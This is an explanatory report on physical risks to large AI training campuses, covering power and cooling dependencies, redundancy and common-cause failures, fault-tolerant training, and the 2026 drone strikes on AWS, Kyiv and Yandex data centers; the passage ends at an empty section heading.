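# Physical risks to giant AI training campuses: attack, sabotage, weather and power failure

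## What an AI training campus is and what it depends on

An AI training campus is a group of data center buildings on one site that share power, cooling and network links and are used mostly to train AI models. During training, a model learns from data, and the finished model then answers people's requests in a stage called inference. Before the AI boom, a data center typically drew less than 100 megawatts (MW), according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026). The largest training campuses now draw around a gigawatt, or 1,000 MW. The city of San Diego averages about 800 MW, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

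Building at this scale concentrates risk. Tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment sits on one site and depends on a few shared connections, so losing one connection may idle all of it.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest, at 1,246 MW, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana (1,037 MW) and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). These figures include only IT power, the electricity the computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%.

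### Abilene as an example

Abilene is probably the best documented of the three. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the site, Oracle owns the chips, and Crusoe developed the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. Crusoe (2025) gives a total floor area of about 4 million square feet (37 hectares) and a total power capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling.

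The campus can hold about 400,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Epoch AI rates their combined computing power as equal to that of about a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The count assumes that Crusoe meant individual chips when it wrote that each building can hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so the literal meaning would be 3.6 million chips per building, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the industry usually uses such phrases to count individual chips.

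Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion by multiplying its IT power by a flat $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and network equipment. By this formula, roughly $21 billion of the campus's value is in computing equipment and $10 billion is in everything else, including the buildings, land and electrical plant.

The power figure is more certain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but for Abilene it also has a September 2026 statement from an Oracle executive that the customer already had six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. The evidence for the last two buildings is weaker. Epoch AI counts them as running since November 1 because earlier buildings took about seven months to go from the same stage of construction to operation.

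OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The campus may also do other work. Crusoe designed the buildings for both training and inference, and Epoch AI warns that operators can split a site among many jobs and users. A stoppage at a "training campus" could therefore also interrupt services that people are using.

### From the transmission line to the chip

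Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, which wastes less energy as heat in the wires. A chip works at about one volt, so most of the electrical equipment on a campus is there to lower the voltage in stages.

The transmission line ends at a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage to a level the campus can distribute. Two substations serve Abilene, and the newer one is several times the size of the older. *Abilene Data Center Development*, a page by Mortenson, the contractor that built both, describes a spare transformer already in service at the larger substation, so that crews can replace another with little downtime.

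Cables carry power from the substation to the buildings at medium voltage (thousands to tens of thousands of volts). Microsoft laid 120 miles of this cable underground at Fairwater, its campus in Wisconsin, according to the company's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. A smaller transformer at or near each building steps the voltage down again, from 35,000 volts to 415 or 480 in an example from *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026).

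The power then passes through switchgear, the large switches and breakers that route power and isolate faults, and then through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with the electronics to run it. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) traces the rest of the path: distribution units for each floor or row, branch circuits to each rack, and converters inside the rack. The converters turn alternating current into direct current and lower the voltage, commonly to 48 volts, then to about 12, then to roughly one volt beside the chip. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes newer designs that distribute direct current at 800 volts, which can cut out some conversions, and others that put batteries in the racks.

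The batteries can carry the load only briefly. In a conventional data center, they do so until backup generators, usually diesel, have started. In *Large Load Risk*, Henry, chief engineer at the grid reliability organization Texas RE, describes a recent case of backup power working at scale. On July 22, 2026, a fault hit a single transmission line in Northern Virginia, and numerous data centers switched to their backup supply. The grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of demand at once, and its frequency spiked. Henry treats this as a danger to the grid, but for the data centers, the backup systems worked as intended.

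A stranger to the subject might assume that every large campus has this protection in full. Many don't. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. At Abilene the on-site gas plant has a capacity of 340 MW according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, an article in a construction trade magazine, and 360 MW according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, which relies on permit documents. Either figure is less than a third of the campus's 1.2 gigawatts. (Crusoe has ordered many more turbines, and Cleanview suspects that most will go to Abilene, but Crusoe hasn't specified where.)

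Microsoft went further at its second Fairwater campus, near Atlanta, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts at 636 MW of IT power and $24.1 billion. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company secured a highly reliable grid supply, so it could omit on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its GPUs. The site does have some energy storage, which Microsoft says is there to smooth power swings.

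### Cooling, water, gas and fiber

Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Racks at Fairwater Atlanta draw about 140 kilowatts each, which produces too much heat for air to carry away, so liquid runs through metal plates pressed against the chips. Coolant distribution units pump the liquid and pass its heat on to chillers or cooling towers, which release it to the outside air (Song et al.). At Fairwater Wisconsin, this last stage consists of 172 fans, each 20 feet across.

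Cooling can take 10 to 20% of a site's power, and its pumps, chillers and fans all run on electricity. If an outage stops the pumps, the servers will have to shut down even if they still have power, so backup power has to cover both the servers and the cooling system.

Water matters less to keeping these sites running than public debate suggests. Abilene circulates the same water in sealed pipes. OpenAI compares the first fill for each building to two Olympic swimming pools. Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* reports that Oracle expects each building to need another 12,000 gallons (45,000 liters) a year after that. A campus like that could lose its municipal supply for some time and keep cooling, as long as its pipes stay intact. Sites with evaporative cooling towers use up water continuously, so they can't go as long without a supply. But the sealed design uses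 more electricity, which makes a campus more dependent on power as it becomes less dependent on water.

A campus that makes its own electricity needs a supply of gas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will use on-site gas plants, mainly to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Gas is the only power source that Epoch AI lists for the site in Shackelford County, next to Abilene. Such a campus still depends on a network outside its fence, but that network is a pipeline and the wells and compressors that supply it, rather than a transmission line.

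Fiber-optic cables inside the campus connect the chips to one another and to the storage that holds the training data. Other cables connect the campus to its users and to the company's other sites. A break in these outside cables would cut off inference immediately, but a training job with its data on site could in principle continue for a while.

A single failure can stop more of a campus when more buildings share the failed part. In Abilene, each building has four data halls of 25 MW around a central utility hall, its own chillers, and its own internal network. A failure in any of these should stay inside one building and disable at most an eighth of the campus. The grid connection, the substations and the gas plant serve the whole site. Microsoft describes cooling at Fairwater as facility-wide and puts hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network, so more of the equipment there is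 shared. Bashir and colleagues treat it as typical for a training campus to put hundreds of megawatts or more behind one shared substation.

### Synchronized training and checkpoints

Even a failure confined to one building can disrupt training beyond it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own slice of the data and works out how the parameters should change. The GPUs then pool their results over the network, all apply the same update, and begin the next step together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, says that if one part is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle until it finishes.

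The chips in a training job work in lockstep, so their power draw rises and falls together. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while the chips compute and 7 MW while they exchange results, and the draw can fall from the higher level to the lower within milliseconds. In an ordinary data center, the demands of millions of unrelated tasks average out. If some of the chips in a training job lose power, the others can't continue to the next step. The software has to stop, regroup the remaining chips, and restart.

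This is also the technical reason for putting so many chips in one place. Signals take time to travel, and every delay in the exchange leaves expensive hardware idle. Microsoft built the Fairwater data centers with two stories partly to shorten the cables between racks. But the chips don't all have to be at one site. Microsoft has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses by dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same job. Russinovich says it did so because training had outgrown the land and power available at one location.

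A checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training, keeps an interruption from ruining a run. It has to include the parameters and whatever else the software needs to resume, such as its place in the data. After a failure, the operators load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. If a run saves every hour and a failure comes at a random moment, it loses half an hour of progress on average and an hour at most, plus however long the site stays down. The checkpoint also has to survive the event, so where it is stored matters as well as how often it is saved. Storage in the same building protects it well against a power cut but poorly against a fire.

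An ordinary cloud data center runs many small, independent programs for many customers, such as websites, email and business software, and often shares that work with other sites. A training campus has far more capacity and devotes most of it to a few jobs, each of which needs thousands of chips working at the same time. Most recorded attacks hit cloud data centers, including the Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that Iran struck in 2026, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars recount for the Modern War Institute. The damage to walls, transformers and cooling equipment is a fairly good guide to what similar attacks would do to a training campus, but because the workloads differ, the effects on customers are a much weaker guide.

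### Exposure, vulnerability and consequence

The risk to a site depends on its exposure, its vulnerability and the consequences of damage, which people often fail to separate. A site is exposed if a hazard or an attacker can reach it, whether or not harm would follow. Its vulnerability is how much damage a given event would do. The consequences are the lost work, interrupted service and equipment to replace that result from that damage.

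A data center in a remote bunker, with one power line and no backup generators, would have low exposure to drones because few attackers could get one near it. Its vulnerability to a grid failure would be total, because losing the line would stop everything. The consequence would depend on what the computers were doing. An hour's outage would be a nuisance if they were training a model and had saved a checkpoint ten minutes earlier, but much worse if they were running a hospital's records.

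The example also shows that a site's exposure and vulnerability depend on the particular event. Each calls for a different remedy. Building farther from an enemy lowers a site's exposure to drones, while thick concrete lowers its vulnerability to those that still reach it.

Fairwater Atlanta is a milder version of the bunker by design. It has no generators or UPS for its GPUs, so it is highly vulnerable to a loss of grid power. Microsoft argues that exposure is low because the local grid rarely fails, and says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. The consequences of an outage are probably smaller too, since training, as Cleanview observes, doesn't need the same uptime guarantees as inference. This seems a reasonable trade for routine faults, but an average is a poor guide to rare events. A site that ran for a century with a single outage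 of three and a half days would also average about 53 minutes a year.

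## Single points of failure and common causes

A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops the whole system. In a data center with one power line and no generators, the line is a single point of failure. Engineers look for these components by checking whether losing each part of a design would stop the system. The answer depends on what they count as the system. At Abilene, for example, the complete failure of one utility hall could shut down its building, but the other seven buildings could keep running.

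A bottleneck limits how much a system can do when everything works, and it need not be a single point of failure. Suppose a campus takes 1,000 MW through five transformers of 200 MW each. The transformers are a bottleneck because the campus can't grow without more of them. But losing one removes a fifth of the power, and the operators can shut down a fifth of the servers and carry on. Conversely, a small controller that limits nothing on a normal day may stop an entire cooling plant when it fails.

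In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components, including backups. If a campus needs four generators and has five, no generator is a single point of failure, but a flood in the yard where they stand would disable all five. Checking each part separately for single points of failure would miss this risk, because the campus can run without any one generator.

By this definition, every GPU in a synchronized AI training job is a single point of failure, since the others can't take the next step without it. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a Meta job of that size has a failure about every 18 minutes. Each failure stops the whole job, but only for about 10 minutes, because the engineers keep spare GPUs ready and restart from a checkpoint. The importance of a single point of failure therefore depends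 heavily on how long it takes to repair or replace, so a large transformer with no spare is a much bigger problem than a GPU.

### N+1 and 2N redundancy

Engineers write N for the number of units that a system needs to carry its full load. A building that needs four generators has N+1 redundancy if it has five, and 2N if it has eight, arranged as two complete sets of four. N+1 covers the loss of any one unit. (Grid planners use a related rule, N-1, under which a power system must keep working after losing any one element. N+1 equipment is one way to meet it.)

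2N costs far more than adding one spare generator, and against unrelated breakdowns it may do no better. Suppose a building needs four generators, and each has a 1% chance of failing to start, independently of the others. With only four, the chance of falling short is 3.9%. A fifth cuts this to about 0.1%, because two would have to fail together. With two separate sets of four that can't lend each other units, the building falls short only if at least one generator fails in each set. The chance of that is 3.9% of 3.9%, or about 0.16%, so eight generators do slightly worse than five. The extra money buys separation, so that a fire in one generator hall or a fault in one set's controls doesn't affect the other set. Putting both sets in the same hall gives up the main benefit of 2N.

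Uptime Institute (2021) publishes the best-known ratings of data center redundancy, which sort designs into four Tiers. Tier I has only basic capacity (N), and Tier II adds some spare components. Tier III requires N+1 for every component and path, so that staff can take any part out of service for maintenance without a shutdown (Uptime Institute, 2020). Tier IV requires several isolated systems and several active power paths, and no single infrastructure failure may affect the computers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. Training campuses don't fit neatly into this scale. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that developers built some large sites quickly, with low-redundancy designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, but that there is more recent evidence of a trend toward Tier III.

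Backup equipment also has to take over when the main supply fails, and it often doesn't. Power was the primary cause of 45% of the latest impactful outages that operators reported to Uptime in 2025, and it remained the top cause in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*. Among power failures, Donnellan and colleagues found that UPS faults were the most common, followed by faults in transfer switches (which move the load from one source to another) and generators, all of which are meant to prevent outages. A survey of outages leaves out every occasion when the backup worked, so these findings don't show that the equipment does more harm than good. But a transfer switch can easily become a single point of failure, because if it is the only switch between two supplies and it jams, the load can't move to the working one.

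AI workloads may wear out a system and its backups at the same time. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power demand are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. If all the batteries in a building have absorbed the same swings for a year, one battery's failure is a reason to doubt the rest. Nuclear plants have long had this kind of problem. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded from plant operating records and risk studies that common-cause failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable, despite their built-in redundancy.

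### Why two feeds may amount to one supply

Availability is the share of time that a system works. Microsoft says Fairwater Atlanta can achieve 99.99% availability ("four nines"), which allows 53 minutes of outage a year. At 99.9% ("three nines"), the allowance is about 8.8 hours.

Two mediocre power feeds can together provide a very reliable supply if they fail independently. Suppose each feed is available 99.9% of the time and can carry a campus's full load. If their failures are unrelated, both are down for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if both feeds come from one substation that is available 99.99% of the time, the campus loses both whenever the substation fails. It should then expect at least 53 minutes of outage a year, about a hundred times the first estimate.

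A second feed from the same substation helps if an excavator cuts one of the cables, but not if the substation catches fire. Two substations can also depend on the same transmission line, so engineers have to trace both supplies upstream to see where they meet. Uptime Institute expects each large campus to need several high-voltage lines, because most facilities will require two sources of energy for reliability, but even those lines usually meet somewhere in the regional grid.

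A fire in west London on March 20, 2025 exposed two of these shared dependencies within half an hour. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, North Hyde substation had an N+1 arrangement of three large transformers, with two carrying the load and the third energized on standby. At 23:21 one of the working transformers failed and caught fire, and the standby took over automatically without any customer losing power.

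The fire then damaged the other working transformer, which stood next to the burning one, and its protection system switched it off at 23:49. The standby was more than 30 meters away, but it had connected to the same transmission circuit as the tripped transformer, so it lost its supply too. More than 71,000 customers lost power, including part of Heathrow Airport.

A 2018 oil sample from the transformer that caught fire had shown moisture at a level that, under guidance from its owner, National Grid, indicated an imminent fault. Nobody took the required action, and National Grid later put off basic maintenance several times. The site also predated the company's standards for spacing and fire barriers between oil-filled equipment. NESO found that National Grid managed these risks through separate processes and had no process for assessing their combined risk to the whole site.

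Heathrow had to close after losing one of its three independent supply points. Each fed a different part of the airport, and the airport didn't normally connect them, because running them in parallel could have sent damaging currents through its network after a fault elsewhere. The loss therefore cut off critical systems, and the plan for rerouting power by hand allowed 10 to 12 hours. Heathrow hadn't considered the loss of a whole supply point likely. Three data centers also lost their supply that night, according to NESO's *Storms Austen and Boelo*, but they kept operating on backup generators, which didn't depend on North Hyde.

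### One site or four

An owner can also spread computing capacity over several sites. Suppose one campus has a 2% chance of a long outage each year, and the owner instead splits the same capacity equally over four sites, each with the same 2% chance. Assume for now that the sites fail independently.

Splitting the capacity equally among four sites, each with a 2% chance of an outage in a given year, leaves the expected loss at 2% but changes how the losses are spread. The chance of losing all four sites in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about 0.00002%. The chance of losing none is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so the chance of losing at least one is 7.8%. In nearly all of those cases, the owner loses exactly one site and keeps three-quarters of the capacity.

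But independence is a strong assumption. Four sites may depend on the same grid, gas supply or control software, and one storm may reach several of them. Suppose that 0.5 percentage points of each site's 2% risk come from a shared cause that stops all four together, and the remaining 1.5 points are independent. The chance of losing all four is then about 0.5%, because four independent failures add almost nothing. That is a quarter of the risk for a single site, but about 30,000 times the risk for four fully independent sites.

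| | One site | Four independent sites | Four sites with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of capacity lost | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of losing everything | 2% | 0.00002% | about 0.5% |
| Chance of losing at least one site | 2% | 7.8% | about 6.3% |

This calculation follows the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. Here β is 0.5 divided by 2, or 25%, which is only an illustration. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the beta-factor model the de facto model for common-cause failures, since the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. The model is crude, because a real storm might disable only two of four sites.

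The model is still useful for judging dispersal. With the same shared cause, two sites would have a 0.52% chance of total loss, while four or forty would have a 0.50% chance. Adding sites makes each separate loss smaller, but beyond two it barely reduces the chance of losing everything. An owner worried about total loss would do better to look for what the sites have in common.

The bottom row of the table matters most for training. When a synchronized job needs all four sites, each site is a single point of failure, so splitting the job raises the chance of a long interruption from 2% to 7.8%. The shared cause helps a little here because some of the outages coincide. Dispersal makes the owner much less likely to lose all its capacity at once, but it helps a particular training run only if the run can continue on the remaining sites.

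### Training that can lose a site

Engineers have been working to keep one failure from stopping a whole training job, mainly because chips fail so often. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's synchronized training stopped so frequently that it did useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the job into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica drops out, and the rest continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. They checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from there.

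Meta's design keeps each replica inside one building and spreads the replicas across different buildings. Losing a building would therefore take out only the replicas inside it, and in principle the training job could continue on the rest.

Google researchers Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) loosened the connection further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and a central synchronizer merges the updates that arrive without waiting for missing groups. They simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With all the chips in one group, training did useful work 40% of the time, even when the group could drop failed chips and continue. With four groups, the figure rose to 73%, and at least one group was training 99% of the time. In real training runs,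 models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, and reports that in tests training continued after the loss of entire groups. This is good evidence that a job spread across four sites can continue without all of them. It is weaker evidence about the largest runs, since Meta's engineers were planning for models with 70 to 900 billion active parameters (those used for any one piece of text). The synchronizer is also a new shared component. Google runs it on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and divides it into one part per group. But if all the parts were at one site, losing that site could still stop the run.

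### Fairwater Atlanta's missing backup power

Microsoft left out backup power for the GPUs at its Atlanta campus, the opposite of the choice made at the three London data centers. It describes the result as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability for the cost of 99.9%. Microsoft mentions the omission only for the GPUs, so storage and network equipment may still have backup.

The financial case for going without backup generators and batteries is strong if the availability figure is right. If Microsoft has to earn back the campus's estimated $24.1 billion over five years, each idle hour wastes about $550,000 of capital, and 53 idle minutes a year waste about half a million dollars. Generators and batteries for 636 MW of computing equipment would cost far more than that to buy and maintain.

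Microsoft also cites speed. Donnellan and colleagues describe a global shortage of generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems that has led some owners to buy secondhand equipment or substitutes from suppliers with no record in data centers. They believe this has contributed to several failures. A developer who can do without some of this equipment doesn't have to wait for it and isn't tempted to buy it secondhand or from an unproven supplier.

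Training can also restart. Even at about 32,000 GPUs, a scale at which Meta's synchronized training worked well, recovery from routine failures took 3 to 5% of GPU time. That is 260 to 440 hours over a year, so another 53 minutes would add little.

An availability figure measures total downtime, not the number of interruptions. One 53-minute outage in a year and 53 one-minute outages both give 99.99%, but without a UPS even a very short power cut can shut the servers down. Each time, the operators have to restart the campus, reload the checkpoint and replace anything that broke. If each restart took an hour, the campus would lose more than two days of training to the 53 short outages.

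Dependence on one outside supply is the more serious limit. Extra lines into the site would protect it if one line failed, but not if the grid itself failed. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia used gas turbines as its main supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the turbines went down for 24 hours and that the site ran on diesel generators in the meantime. Without such backup, a 24-hour grid failure at Atlanta would stop the GPUs for at least the full day.

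Microsoft hasn't made the same choice everywhere. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* identifies backup generators in satellite images of that campus's first building, although images can't show how much of the load they would carry. The generators would protect work that runs only in Wisconsin. But if the Wisconsin and Georgia campuses were training one model in lockstep, a blackout in Georgia would leave the Wisconsin chips powered but unable to take the next training step.

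## What drones and missiles did to data centers in 2026

Data center owners build in redundancy mostly for accidents and wear, such as a failed transformer or a cut cable. In 2026, three countries attacked data centers from the air. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March and April, Russia struck data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine struck three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the Gulf strikes as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

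### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each of its data center regions into availability zones, each containing one or more data centers. Customers who keep copies of their work in several zones should be able to keep operating if one fails. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its United Arab Emirates (UAE) region in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

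In the first days of March 2026, drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a drone strike near a facility in Bahrain damaged it too. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by March 3 AWS was warning customers to expect a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region had outages. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military.

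Iranian drones struck Bahrain again in April, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). A second zone failed, and the whole region went offline. One likely reason is that many distributed databases accept a change only when a majority of their copies agree. With copies in three zones, such a database can survive the loss of one zone but not two.

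On September 15, AWS announced in two notices that some customer data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes both. AWS couldn't restore data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. Six months after the first strikes, AWS was still working on recovery in the other two UAE zones and on the equipment that the whole UAE region shares.

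*Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an article by the national security specialist Connor Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the loss at two facilities. The AWS notices describe a wider loss, since Bahrain lost all of its zones and a zone can contain several data centers. AWS said the damage had spread over multiple zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Customers who had followed the usual advice and spread their data over several zones in Bahrain could still lose it, because every copy was in the same small country.

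According to AWS, most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that they could still reach. The company is replacing the infrastructure in the UAE and promised news on restoring service there "in the coming months". It promised only an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Data centers in Kyiv

Russia had attacked Ukrainian telecommunications throughout the war, and a strike in July damaged one of Kyiv's key data centers. In September the attacks became much more frequent. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that about ten data centers in Kyiv were damaged that month, Pervak reported in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*.

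The best documented attack is a drone strike on September 23, which also killed two people and injured at least 43 across the city. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems afterward, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, collected statements from several providers, and their experiences differed a good deal:

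- Utels lost power at a damaged data center that held its core network equipment. It restored service to most customers within about two hours.
- Pautina reported hits on several sites and damage to critical equipment and communication lines. Nearly half of its network went down for a time.
- Crazy Network blamed a strike on an internet exchange, a site where networks pass traffic to one another. Its outages reached beyond Kyiv to customers in Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region.

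Customers in Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi, far to the southwest of Kyiv, lost service because of damage in Kyiv. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have hit two data centers that served Ukraine's military and intelligence agencies, but Ukrainian authorities haven't confirmed this.

Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two more strikes that followed within three days. On September 25, Russian forces hit an office building that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. The attack damaged the data center, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites. On September 26, Russian forces hit another office building, which housed a data center of the company Cosmonova. Cosmonova had to shut it down, and several television channels went off the air.

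These two cases support the idea that backup sites are valuable, but the damage to the two buildings may have been very different, and the only evidence for the better outcome is Datagroup's account of its own performance. Both data centers were also small enough to fit inside an ordinary office building, which makes it comparatively easy to keep a spare.

### Yandex's sites in Russia

Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's data centers in October 2026. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxi, delivery, payment and email services, and rents out cloud computing, as AWS does. The drones hit its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8; the one in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, the following night; and the one in Vladimir, east of Moscow, on the night of October 10–11. Kaluga is the largest of Yandex's data centers and one of the largest in Russia,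 according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

Yandex said work at Sasovo had "completely halted" and part of the Kaluga site was out of action. It later reported that the Vladimir site was fully offline. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes serious damage at all three sites.

The outages left people unable to order taxis, make payments or check their email, and took down banks, retailers, online marketplaces and news sites that relied on Yandex's infrastructure. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, the outages were so widespread because much of Russia's data storage market depended on Yandex, and the company hadn't designed its data centers with drones in mind.

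For the second claim, Meduza points out that on October 11 Yandex added drone and missile attacks to the events for which its user agreement accepts no liability. This is rather weak evidence, since an omission from the user agreement doesn't show that the engineers had left such attacks out of their plans. The company's emergency drills are better evidence. According to BBC News Russian, which Meduza cites, Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five.

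This kind of drill tests the loss of any one element, known as N-1. If the six data centers were the same size and could all do the same work, losing one would raise the load on each of the others by 20%, losing two by 50%, and losing three by 100%. Yandex lost two completely and a third in part, so on these assumptions the remaining sites would have needed 50% to 100% more capacity than they normally used. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode, and Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

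The drills probably still helped. Russia's digital minister said Yandex had quickly moved key systems to reserve sites it had prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped with extra ones. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the company had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). This is much faster than AWS in the Gulf, but the two companies may not mean the same thing by recovery, because Yandex could restore a service by running it somewhere else, while AWS was also trying to bring back particular zones.

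Yandex's data took longer to recover than its services. On November 10 the company announced that it had restored 97.16% of the customer data in Yandex Cloud and that the other 2.84% was lost. It attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and the lack of any backup on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that the loss could be roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex has since turned backups on by default and is spreading its cloud over new, separate locations in the Russian regions.

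The figures for Yandex Disk, a consumer file storage service, show how misleading an early count of losses can be. On November 19, users could reach 99.55% of their data, and the company said a file that wouldn't open wasn't necessarily lost, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). By December 2, access had risen to 99.99%, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), so nearly all the data that users couldn't reach on November 19 had survived.

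Ukraine hit another data center in the week after the Vladimir strike. It belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and was still under construction. An attack on an unfinished site can delay new capacity but doesn't interrupt any existing service there.

### How damage spreads from the point of impact

In March, AWS reported structural damage to its buildings, disruption to the power supply, and water damage from putting out fires. Only the structural damage has to be close to the impact.

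A small area of damage can stop a large area of computing if it disables power or cooling equipment. Servers in an intact hall are useless if the equipment that feeds them has failed, as Utels found in Kyiv. Kahn notes that data centers depend on cooling units, generators and gas turbines that stand in the open, and that damage to these can take a site offline without any hit on the server halls. Operators then have to shut the servers down to protect them. The outage may be long, but most of the expensive equipment survives, and the servers should work again once power and cooling return.

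Fire is worse because it spreads to things the explosion didn't touch. Water from sprinklers and firefighters' hoses can also run well beyond the burnt area. It can short-circuit live electronics, and it can leave residues and start corrosion even in equipment that has lost power.

Smoke can travel farther still, particularly where a data center cools its servers with outside air. Yandex's sites use direct free cooling, in which fans draw in outdoor air, filter it and blow it past the servers. This saves electricity in a cold climate because it needs little mechanical refrigeration, but after a fire the fans may carry soot into halls that the flames never reach.

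Soot and other combustion products damage electronics in two ways, according to specialists interviewed by the Russian science outlet T-invariant for the article that Meduza republished. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, so particles can bridge the closely spaced metal tracks on a server's circuit board and cause a short circuit, which may burn out the board. Other combustion products corrode the tracks and connectors. Cutting the power early should prevent short circuits, but corrosion can continue until somebody cleans the equipment.

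The specialists acknowledged that much depends on the condition of the filters. They also thought that liquid-cooled equipment would be better protected in a fire. Yandex announced in summer 2026 that it was starting to install liquid cooling in its existing halls, but the specialists doubted that it had finished converting all of them.

Undamaged sites can also be affected because they have to take over the lost work, as Yandex's three undamaged data centers did. If their operators had accepted more work than the sites could handle, the failures might have spread to services that had been running normally. Emergency mode is a way to avoid this, but it means refusing some customers.

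### Were Yandex's supercomputers damaged?

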